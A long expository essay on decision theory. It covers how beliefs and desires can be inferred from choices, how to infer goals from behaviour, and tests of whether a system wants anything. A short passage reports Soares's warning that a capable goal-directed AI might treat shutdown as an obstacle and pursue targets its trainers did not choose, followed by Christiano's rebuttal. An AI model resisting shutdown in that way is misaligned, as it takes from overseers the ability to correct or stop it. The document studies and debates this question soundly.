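Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour "resource rationality", which treats apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited time and computing power. For example, acting from habit can save an agent from lengthy planning. But the analyst must then also specify how much avoiding the effort of thinking is worth to the agent. If a diner pays a cent too much for a slice of pizza, perhaps avoiding the effort of working out the right price was worth more than a cent to her. An analyst who can set that value freely can excuse any mistake. One check is to give the diner more time,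 which should reduce her mistakes if she was saving effort on thinking.

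## Can desires and predictions be told apart by watching choices?

An analyst who has decided what the agent is, what its options are and which outcomes to distinguish still has to supply the probabilities and utilities. Often the only evidence is what the agent chooses, and we can't infer either from a choice without knowing the other. For example, we can tell from someone's bet on rain how likely they think rain is only if we know how much they want the prize.

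### Ramsey's method

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey avoided the circularity by starting with what he called an "ethically neutral" proposition, one that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. Suppose the traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least has a banknote in her pocket. She has never looked at its serial number and doesn't care whether it is odd or even.

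We offer her two gambles. One sends her to Cardiff if the number is even and to Amsterdam if it is odd, and the other does the reverse. She prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, so if she thought an even number more likely, she would prefer the gamble that pairs it with Cardiff. If she has no preference between the gambles, she must think odd and even equally likely. This gives us a probability of 1/2 without measuring any of her desires.

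We can then use this even chance to measure her desires. Let Amsterdam be worth 0 and Cardiff 1. If she is indifferent between Dublin for certain and an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, Dublin is worth 0.5. If she is also indifferent between Bangkok for certain and an even chance of Cardiff or Dublin, Bangkok is worth 0.75. With enough destinations, we could keep halving the gaps and measure the rest as finely as we like.

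Once we have her utilities, we can use them to measure her other beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between Dublin for certain and a gamble that sends her to Bangkok if it rains at home tomorrow and to Amsterdam if it doesn't. If q is her probability of rain, then

0.75 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 0.5

so q is 2/3.

The method works only if she already chooses by expected utility, since we used the formula at every step. Ramsey originally presented the resulting numbers as measurements of something psychological. *Probability and Partial Belief*, his 1929 postscript, instead treats them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

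The method also requires the banknote to be neutral. Suppose the traveller is superstitious, and every trip is worth 50% more to her if the number is even. She will be indifferent between the first two gambles if she gives an even number a probability of 0.4, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1. We would wrongly record her probability as 0.5, and repeating the test with Bangkok in place of Cardiff would give the same result.

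### Two walkers with one umbrella

The same difficulty affects the walker from the original example, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella and whom we can call the hopeful walker. A second, gloomy walker could think the probability of rain is 0.6 and have utilities that are half the hopeful walker's in rain and 1.75 times the hopeful walker's in dry weather.

| | Hopeful walker | Gloomy walker |
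|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Carry the umbrella, rain | 8 | 4 |
| Carry the umbrella, no rain | 8 | 14 |
| Go without, rain | 0 | 0 |
| Go without, no rain | 10 | 17.5 |
| Expected utility of carrying | 8 | 8 |
| Expected utility of going without | 7 | 7 |

Every product of a probability and a utility is the same for both walkers. For example, carrying the umbrella in the rain adds 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to the hopeful walker's total and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to the gloomy walker's. Both take the umbrella, but the hopeful walker thinks rain is unlikely and would hate to get wet, while the gloomy walker expects rain, minds getting wet less, and is more annoyed by carrying an umbrella when it stays dry.

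Offering the two walkers bets doesn't help to tell their desires from their predictions. Suppose each extra dollar is worth 1 to the hopeful walker in any weather. The same rescaling makes it worth 0.5 to the gloomy walker if it rains and 1.75 if it stays dry. The hopeful walker is indifferent between a bet that pays $7 if it rains and one that pays $3 if it stays dry, since 0.3 × 7 and 0.7 × 3 are both 2.1. The gloomy walker is indifferent too, since 0.6 × 7 × 0.5 and 0.4 × 3 × 1.75 are also both 2.1.

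Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general rule. If P(s) is an agent's probability for state s, we can substitute any other probabilities Q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and adjust the utilities to compensate:

U′(o, s) = U(o, s) × P(s) / Q(s)

An observer who knew the agent's preferences among all possible acts still couldn't tell which probabilities were the real ones.

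Savage's theorem seems to avoid this because it assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Carrying the umbrella is worth 8 to the hopeful walker whatever the weather, but 4 or 14 to the gloomy walker, so the assumption selects the hopeful description. Savage's axioms don't justify this selection. They can require an agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, but the two walkers make the same choices, so they satisfy any such requirement equally well. When the mathematician Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter, Savage admitted it was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

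### Finding out what someone expects

The problem arises in practical decisions such as buying insurance. Tsakas, adapting an example from Aumann and Savage's letters, imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think the chance of recovery is 90%. But she would enjoy money more if he were well enough to share it. If a dollar is worth six times as much to her when he recovers, her indifference implies that she thinks the chance is only 60%.

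Tsakas solves this by adding a second uncertainty that matters to her only through her husband's health. Suppose he joins a drug trial without knowing it, with an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took. We can therefore ask her to bet on whether he took the drug, with the bet called off unless he recovers. Money changes hands only if he recovers, so the extra value it has for her in that case can't distort the odds she accepts. A similar bet, called off unless he stays paralysed, gives her odds for the other case.

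Suppose the bets show that she would think it 60% likely that he took the drug if he recovered, and 20% likely if he didn't. She also knows that the overall chance of getting the drug is 50%. If r is her probability that he recovers, then

0.6 × r + 0.2 × (1 − r) = 0.5

so r is 0.75. She therefore gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 to his taking the placebo and recovering. Since the chance of the placebo is 0.5, her probability that he recovers without the drug is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. This is what she believed before the trial, and it confirms that 60% was the correct reading of her insurance choice.

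This method still needs assumptions. The drug mustn't have side effects that she would mind, and it must affect her estimate of his recovery, or her bets couldn't be used to infer that estimate. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. It is much more plausible that she doesn't care which pill a healthy husband took than that she doesn't care whether he is healthy.

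Savage's framework doesn't let the agent influence which state occurs, but other methods do. Suppose both walkers are carrying umbrellas and can choose between two equally pleasant paths, one with less rain. The hopeful walker doesn't care which path they take, because carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to them in either weather. The gloomy walker takes the drier path, because carrying an umbrella is worth 14 to them in dry weather and 4 in the rain.

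Someone who still believed in the 0.6 probability could add 10 to both of the gloomy walker's utilities under rain. This changes none of the original choices and makes the umbrella worth 14 in any weather, so this walker wouldn't care about the paths either. But the two walkers still differ in how far a path would have to lower the chance of rain before they were indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. The hopeful walker needs a drop of 10 percentage points, from 30% to 20%, while the revised gloomy walker needs a drop of about 13, from 60% to 47%. To tell them apart this way, an observer has to know how much the choice of path changes the chance of rain.

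Giving the walkers new information doesn't necessarily help tell them apart. Suppose they see a barometer reading that is more likely on dry days than on wet ones. Both will leave the umbrella at home if the reading is more than 12/7 times as likely on dry days. The gloomy walker starts out more confident of rain but needs less reassurance to go without an umbrella, and these differences cancel exactly. Tsakas considers a 2019 method by Jay Lu, which also relies on giving the agent information, very promising. But it requires observing how often the agent makes each choice with different sources of information, so it may need a lot of data.

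The desires and predictions of expected utility maximisers may be unusually hard to tell apart. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, shows that observers can often identify both utilities and beliefs uniquely when agents follow certain other theories, which let agents treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Tsakas notes that some other alternatives to expected utility have the same problem.

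In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2017), Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices, such as preferences about hypothetical situations. The drug trial uses only bets, but it doesn't refute this, because the assumption that the woman doesn't care about the drug for its own sake comes from what we know about wives and medicine.

### What a representation theorem leaves open

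Even if an observer could determine the utilities in every state, a representation theorem wouldn't show that the resulting numbers exist in the agent's mind. The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued this in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) by showing that the same preferences can be described using beliefs that break the rules of probability.

Zynda's alternative beliefs run from 1, for something that is certainly false, to 10, for something that is certainly true. We get them from ordinary probabilities by multiplying by 9 and adding 1. The hopeful walker then believes in rain to degree 3.7 and in dry weather to degree 7.3. These add up to 11, although it is certain that one or the other will happen and certainty is only 10. Probabilities can't behave like this. To keep the walker's choices the same, we also change the formula:

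V(a) = Σ (b(s) − 1) × U(o)

where b(s) is the degree of belief in state s, and o is the outcome of act a in that state. Carrying the umbrella scores 2.7 × 8 + 6.3 × 8 = 72, and going without scores 6.3 × 10 = 63. These are nine times the expected utilities, so the walker still carries the umbrella. The choices alone don't show whether the walker has probabilities and maximises expected utility, or has these other beliefs and maximises V.

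It seems reasonable to suspect that Zynda has only changed the units, because his two descriptions agree about which events are more likely than others. The same can't be said of the hopeful and gloomy walkers, who disagree about whether it will probably rain. In a draft paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, the philosopher Edward Elliott examines when two such descriptions are different ways of saying the same thing.

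Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a cash machine as a bank teller who never tires of work, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but keeps his own preferences. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem would assign him his old beliefs and desires, because it uses only his preferences.

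Meacham and Weisberg argue that anyone who denies that a person's preferences could fail to match their beliefs and desires in this way is making an extra assumption about how the three are connected. They ask what supports that assumption.

If expected utility theory is a factual claim about people, the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Any choice fits the theory if we can freely redescribe outcomes, such as by saying that these people get a special pleasure from a large percentage discount. Beliefs can also affect what people do without working through their preferences. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk.

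Meacham and Weisberg also object to the weaker claim that the theorem's numbers roughly match people's beliefs and desires. They argue that rival theories match them better, and that what expected utility theory gets right was already common knowledge, such as that people risk more on what they are more confident about.

The alternative is to define "belief" and "desire" as the numbers in the theorem. But then most people would have no beliefs or desires, because they violate the axioms. Advising people to maximise expected utility would also be pointless, since anyone with beliefs and desires in this sense would do so automatically.

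These arguments work against using a representation theorem to say what belief and desire are. They are much weaker against someone who, like Yudkowsky, starts with the ordinary idea that people want and expect things and uses the formula to describe how the two combine. But that person needs a source of evidence other than the theorem about what people want and expect.

### Goals and the procedures that serve them

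So far we have assumed that the agent chooses well by its own standards. If it might also make mistakes, the observer has a third unknown. A walker who leaves an umbrella behind might expect dry weather, might not mind getting wet, or might have forgotten it.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer the rewards they are pursuing. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and limitations. They even assume that the observer has complete knowledge of the environment and of what the agent would do in every situation.

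Even this observer can't work out the goals. Suppose a walker always takes an umbrella when it looks like rain. All of the following descriptions fit:

- The walker wants to stay dry and plans well.
- The walker wants to get wet and always picks the action that serves this goal worst.
- The walker wants nothing, and has a planner that would produce the same behaviour whatever the goal.
- The walker gets a reward for each action that they in fact take, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

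The last description is a version of Shah's method for fitting a utility function to anything. The one before it shows that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, because we can pair the goal with a planner that ignores it.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any pair that fits the walker's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The two strangest descriptions are almost that simple. The program for the planner that ignores its goals contains only the behaviour and an instruction to produce it. The program for the reward for doing whatever the walker does contains the behaviour and a short rule that compares each action with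 it.

A sensible description of a real person probably has to be longer, since it must separate what they want from the mistakes they make. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planning would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone doesn't settle such details, because people from different cultures disagree about what counts as a mistake, and even the same person judges it differently on different occasions.

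This part of the argument is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann can't define a sensible description precisely, and program lengths depend on the programming language. But their proof that we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite is more secure. We can turn the walker who wants to stay dry into the one who wants to get wet by putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner. In any reasonable language, this adds almost nothing to the program's length.

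A helper that made this mistake about the walker could do harm, for example by hiding the umbrella. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if a helper doesn't know the right reward function, then whatever it does, its losses under some possible reward function are at least half as large as the worst possible.

### Narrowing the possibilities

No one believes that people with umbrellas are trying to get wet, so we must be using some other assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" because they concern which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One is Lewis's Principle of Charity, under which the interpreter assumes that Karl thinks much as they would in his place. If Karl has read a forecast giving a 30% chance of rain, charity favours the hopeful description over the gloomy one. It also rules out the planner that always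 does the worst thing.

Charity works well between people because they share many desires and beliefs, such as a dislike of being soaked and the belief that forecasts are fairly reliable. An interpreter can assume less about an octopus, or about Karl if he grew up somewhere with very different ideas about what is worth wanting.

Engineers usually make a more exact assumption, that people are rational apart from random noise. On this model, the probability that the walker picks act a is proportional to exp(EU(a)). If taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 8 and leaving it has 7, the walker takes it about 73% of the time. The frequency of mistakes then shows how much better one option is than the other. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. If the walker is always in a rush on Mondays and forgets the umbrella, an engineer using this model will conclude that the walker doesn't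 mind getting wet on Mondays.

Another approach is to vary the environment, for example by swapping the cities behind the traveller's two doors to see if she just likes left-hand doors. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that watching an agent behave optimally in a wide enough range of environments removes this sort of ambiguity. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved that an observer can recover a noisily rational agent's rewards, up to an added constant, by watching it act in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors.

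These results make it much easier to infer what an agent wants if we already know its planner, meaning how it turns wants into actions. They don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which we don't know the planner either. A walker who wants to get wet but always chooses the worst action for that goal will behave exactly like one who wants to stay dry and plans well, however many environments we try.

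Observers can also use evidence other than choices, such as asking the walkers whether they expect rain. Meacham and Weisberg point out that belief is connected to perception, memory and emotion as well as to preference, so a sunny afternoon should surprise a gloomy walker more than a hopeful one. Reports can be unreliable, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and often fail to notice their own biases. Even when a walker honestly says "I expect rain", an observer has to assume that the walker means what other people mean by it.

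## How could one tell that a system wants and predicts at all?

The two walkers with umbrellas clearly want and expect something, even if an observer can't tell what. It isn't obvious that a bacterium, a thermostat or a computer program wants or predicts anything. Shah's recipe gives even a twitching robot a utility function, so an observer needs a stricter test.

### Soares's blender

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a behavioural sense of "wanting", in which a system wants an outcome if it reaches that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. His example, which he credits to Yudkowsky, is a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But suppose one spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry,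 filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. We might then start talking about its goals, without claiming to know what was going on inside it.

The variety of obstacles matters. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the rim, even if someone nudges it on the way. But if someone sticks a ring of clay halfway down, the marble stops there, because it never climbs in order to get lower later. The twitching robot also fails this test if it does nothing about a strap that stops it from twitching. Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program has some of it, since it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

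Soares used this definition to argue that two facts about the AI systems of 2023 were more or less the same: they were poor at long, hard tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and they didn't seem to want much. His reason was that long tasks bring surprises that nobody can plan for individually. Suppose a biologist's project involves 20 experiments with two possible results each, and every result affects what to do next. A complete plan would have over a million branches. It is much easier to keep the aim fixed and work out each step as the results come in. A system that switched aims at every setback would rarely finish.

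Soares added that the system's target need not be the one its trainers chose. He also warned that a system good at getting around obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

### Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system could be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. He suggested asking the same system which action would produce the most Y. If it answers just as well, it may simply be good at predicting what actions lead to. A satnav, for example, can find a way around closed roads to Oxford, but it can do the same for Cambridge if that is the destination entered.

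Soares's defenders answered that asking the system one question isn't enough, because in a world full of surprises someone has to keep consulting it as events unfold. Another commenter didn't see why asking many times should differ from asking once. The commenter imagined a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of the system's work by how promising it looks. The project might succeed even if the system cared only about the next rating, much as companies achieve long-term goals through employees who only do what their manager asks.

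One commenter on Soares's side accepted much of this, but argued that a language model combined with instructions and a program that keeps querying it still wants something, because the combined system pursues whatever goal is in its instructions. The commenter pointed out that Soares had written about wanting in general, not just hidden or uncontrollable wanting. Christiano replied that people can change this sort of want by changing the instructions, whereas arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to do so.

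Christiano's objection is strong. Soares's definition of wanting makes it nearly a tautology that anything that finishes a long task despite many obstacles wanted to finish it. The definition can't also establish that the system will resist being shut down or given a new task, which is a separate claim about its behavior. Christiano did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, especially reward or something that went along with reward in training, but he doubted that this had much to do with the length of the task.

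The dispute also depends on where the agent ends, one of the five questions an analyst has to settle. Another commenter said that a calculator is a tool even when it is part of a larger system that is not a tool.

Another commenter offered a testable prediction, giving a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI systems would write novels that blind judges liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, the commenter was 85% confident that a system as "tool-like" as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could do it. Someone replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about how to measure "tool-like".

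### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett has long argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it, which would make it possible to measure whether a system has them. We can predict what something will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance. We can also treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires recommend, which he calls the intentional stance.

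Like Soares, Dennett doesn't require anything in particular inside the system, but the two tests can give different results. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster loses every game, so she doesn't reliably bring about the outcome she wants. Yet we can predict many of her moves, such as moving her queen out of danger, by assuming she is trying to win.

Dennett's test is also stricter than the as-if reading, because a utility function can fit a system's choices, as one does for the twitching robot, without helping anyone predict them.

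### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. A "device" description of a system lists how it responds to each input. An "agent" description gives a goal, and predicts that the system will usually choose the best action for reaching it. If the observer starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

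where G is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons were the possible goals. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it, which still allows more than 100 trillion different devices. The scores below are negative logarithms of G and D, so the lower score marks the better prediction.

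| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Went round in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device, because the exact scores differ by 6.85. The odds are even higher, nearly 100,000 to 1, for the triangle that took a poor route to the blue balloon. That balloon was hard to reach, so few simple reflexes would have got there.

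The verdict depends on which goals the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. It looked like a device to an observer who assumed that goals never change, and like an agent to one who allowed for occasional changes of goal. The test also relies only on behaviour. The experimenters could steer the triangle, so a person with goals may have been steering the "device" that went round in circles.

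### A thermostat and a chess program

To apply this test more widely, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each description a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

A thermostat can be described briefly as a device, "if the temperature is below the setting, heat", or as an agent, "keep the temperature near the setting". Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in an ordinary room, so watching the thermostat for longer doesn't help to choose between them. If the device description is three bits shorter, the odds stay at 8 to 1 in its favour. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues explain this by the similar lengths of the two descriptions.

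Suppose a chess program has 30 legal moves in each position. An observer who assumes that it wants to win can pick out three good moves in each position and gives each of them a probability of 0.3. If the program always plays one of the three, each move is nine times as likely under this assumption as under random play. After ten moves the factor is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

A better rival to the agent description is the program's own code, which predicts every move with certainty. Suppose the code is a million bits longer than the agent description. It then starts out far less probable, but its odds relative to the agent description rise by a factor of 1/0.3 with each move. The two become equally probable after about 576,000 moves, or more than 14,000 games of 40 moves each. Until then, the observer does better to treat the program as wanting to win.

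A device description can also consist of a general-purpose planner with a goal written into it. It need only be longer than the agent description by the length of the planner, so an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the two kinds apart. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. But their agents are not penalised for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose lowering the agents' starting weights to compensate. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

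### How well a goal predicts choices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random choice instead of with a device. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let the utility of getting the cheese be 1 and of missing it −1. An observer who expects the mouse to pursue cheese imperfectly can use the engineers' model of noisy rationality:

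P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

The number β represents how reliably the mouse chooses the better option. The observer picks the β that predicts the mouse best, which is ln 2 here, since 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The goal-directedness of the mouse is the average logarithm of the probability this model gives to its choices, minus the same average for a coin toss:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

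A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score stays the same if we rescale the utilities, as it should. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, so the measure doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for anything that does worse than chance would fix this.

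An observer who doesn't know what the goal might be can try a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. The class can't include every utility function, because if utilities can depend on the system's own actions, every system that doesn't choose at random can get the maximum score, including the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals only with respect to features of the world that the observer chooses, such as where the cheese ends up. A low score may therefore just mean that the observer chose the wrong features.

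On this measure, a thermostat that heats whenever the room is too cold, and only then, gets the maximum score of ln 2, or about 0.69, per decision with respect to temperature. It was a borderline case on the agent–device test because that test compares two explanations, a goal and a simple reflex, and both explain the thermostat equally well. The chess program can score up to ln 30, or about 3.4, per move, because picking a good move out of 30 is much stronger evidence of a goal than picking the right option out of two.

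For the same reason, systems score lower on goals that are easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues studied ideal policies for reaching a target area on a windy grid beside a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for that goal fell, because more policies could reach it by luck.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead ask how the policy probably came about. They calculate how many times as likely it is to result from choosing a random reward and then a near-optimal policy for that reward as from choosing a policy at random. A stricter version puts the reward in only a few places, so that doing well requires planning far ahead. Using a classifier in randomly generated worlds with ten states, they found that goal-directed policies stayed in place less often and kept more states within reach.

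They also tested the idea on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on one random word fragment in each text, as a stand-in for rare rewards, and others on every fragment. A classifier could usually identify which training a copy had received by its internal activity. This is weak evidence about goals, because the two kinds of training could leave different traces even in a model without goals.

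### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This test doesn't depend on how compactly anyone can describe the system.

Suppose an electrician swaps the heater for a cooler, so that the thermostat's "on" signal now makes the room colder. The thermostat still switches on whenever the room is too cold, so it isn't an agent on this definition. A person who wanted the room warm would leave the cooler off. The two descriptions of the thermostat also no longer predict its behaviour equally well, because "keep the temperature near the setting" now gives the wrong prediction.

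To test the chess program, suppose we change the rules so that the player who gets checkmated wins. A program that searches ahead using whatever rules we give it will start trying to get checkmated. A program that has learned a fixed response to each position will keep attacking. Programs that don't search can still be strong. Orseau and colleagues point out that one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level without looking ahead. They think it strongly invites the intentional stance, since "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights. But with its weights fixed, the network would fail the changed-rules test. The network together with its training process might pass, because further training under the new rules would change how it plays.

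MacDermott and colleagues note that the definition gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that the analyst must first label which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them. But they suggest that changes of this kind could help distinguish true goals from those that merely fit the behaviour seen so far.

### Does success require prediction?

The fixed Go network shows that a system can look as if it wants something without making any forecasts while it plays. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour in general doesn't need an internal model of the world, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents do need one if they achieve a wide enough range of goals.

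Their theorem assumes that:

- The world has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and doesn't choose at random.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, which can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. A step may be something to achieve now, at the next moment or eventually. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n.
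- For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to satisfy any axioms of rationality. It shows that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can work out the probability p that a given action in a given state has a given result. The error is at most

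√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error in the estimated probabilities shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. Richens and colleagues call the full set of these estimates a world model, because it is enough to simulate what would happen under any plan.

In the proof, we extract the agent's model by offering it a kind of bet. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with probability 0.35 on each push and then closes again. We don't know this probability, but the robot has learned to deal with the door. We give it the goal of either pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in 20 pushes, or pressing a blue button and then having it open more than k times. The robot must press a button before it pushes the door, so its choice shows which result it treats as more likely.

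We repeat this with different values of k. With k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 42%, so a perfect robot presses blue. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is about 60%, so it presses red. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from the value of k at which the robot switches to red and divide by the number of pushes, which gives 6.5/20 = 0.325, close to the true 0.35. The goal has a depth of 41, because each push counts as two steps and the button as one, and the theorem guarantees an error of no more than about 0.11. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take a depth of more than 4,500. Doing the same for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

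This differs from Savage's theorem, which assigns beliefs and desires to any agent whose choices obey his axioms, however little it knows about the world. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities, because only an agent that has somehow absorbed them could succeed so often. They can separate prediction from desire because they supply the goal themselves and assume the agent pursues it competently. Like Christiano's question-answering system, their agent will pursue one goal as readily as another, so their theorem gives no reason to think it wants anything of its own.

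Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a random world with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 after the agents had learned from 500 steps of experience to 0.034 after 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents had explicit models and used them to plan, so the experiment shows only that the method can find an existing model. The claim that agents built without a model must acquire one rests on the proof.

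### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem's guarantee does not cover agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limits on any of the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly.

Suppose the robot has one chance to get through either of two doors. It only needs to know which door is more likely to open, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. If the doors are equally likely to open, either choice is optimal, whatever that chance is. So an observer who sees only the choice can't rule out any probability for either door. In the earlier bets, the robot had to compare long runs of results, and which run was more likely depended on the actual probability.

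A thermostat can do its job without a model, since it only has to pick whichever of its two actions brings the temperature closer to the setting. The theorem doesn't cover the chess program either, although chess requires looking far ahead. A pawn can't move backwards, so the game can't return to some earlier positions, and many real situations are irreversible in the same way. A program built only to win also hasn't shown that it can achieve other goals. Even for agents that the theorem does cover, the model may leave out a rare event, because an imperfect agent can do well enough while ignoring it.

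### What "containing a model" means

Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy encodes the model, but they don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain a model in this sense, although no part of the table would make a forecast.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could choose between the red and blue buttons by coin toss every time, and we would learn nothing from its choices.

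Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't need to see which state it is in, and that the result holds even if every state looks the same. The agent can achieve the goals in the proof by choosing its first action well and then wandering at random until it has tried the door often enough, though it may never find out that it has succeeded. The result depends on stating the goals in terms of what really happens. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the agent can be perfect without knowing anything about how the world works. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because wandering at random would be too slow.

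## How well do the choices of people and animals fit?

People clearly have desires and expectations, so for them the open question is how closely their choices follow the formula. Shah's recipe can fit a utility function to any behaviour, but only because it lets outcomes include everything the agent did. Economists usually fix the outcomes in advance, assuming that a shopper cares only about how much of each good she takes home and that more is better. Given her budget and the prices she faced, some patterns of purchases then fit no utility function.

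### A shopper who contradicts herself

Suppose a shopper spends $12 a week on apples and bread.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 loaves |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves |

In week 1, the basket she bought in week 2 would have cost 5 × $1 + 2 × $2 = $9, so she could have bought it and spent the other $3 on extra apples. That would have been better than the week 2 basket alone, but she chose the week 1 basket, so the week 1 basket must have a higher utility than the week 2 basket. In week 2, the week 1 basket would also have cost $9, so by the same reasoning the week 2 basket must have the higher utility. No utility function that increases with the amount of each good allows both choices.

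The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that involve a chain of choices. A shopper reveals a preference for x over y if she buys x when she could have afforded y. If a chain of such choices leads from x to z, GARP requires that she never buys z when x would have cost less than she spent. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of such purchases fits some continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP.

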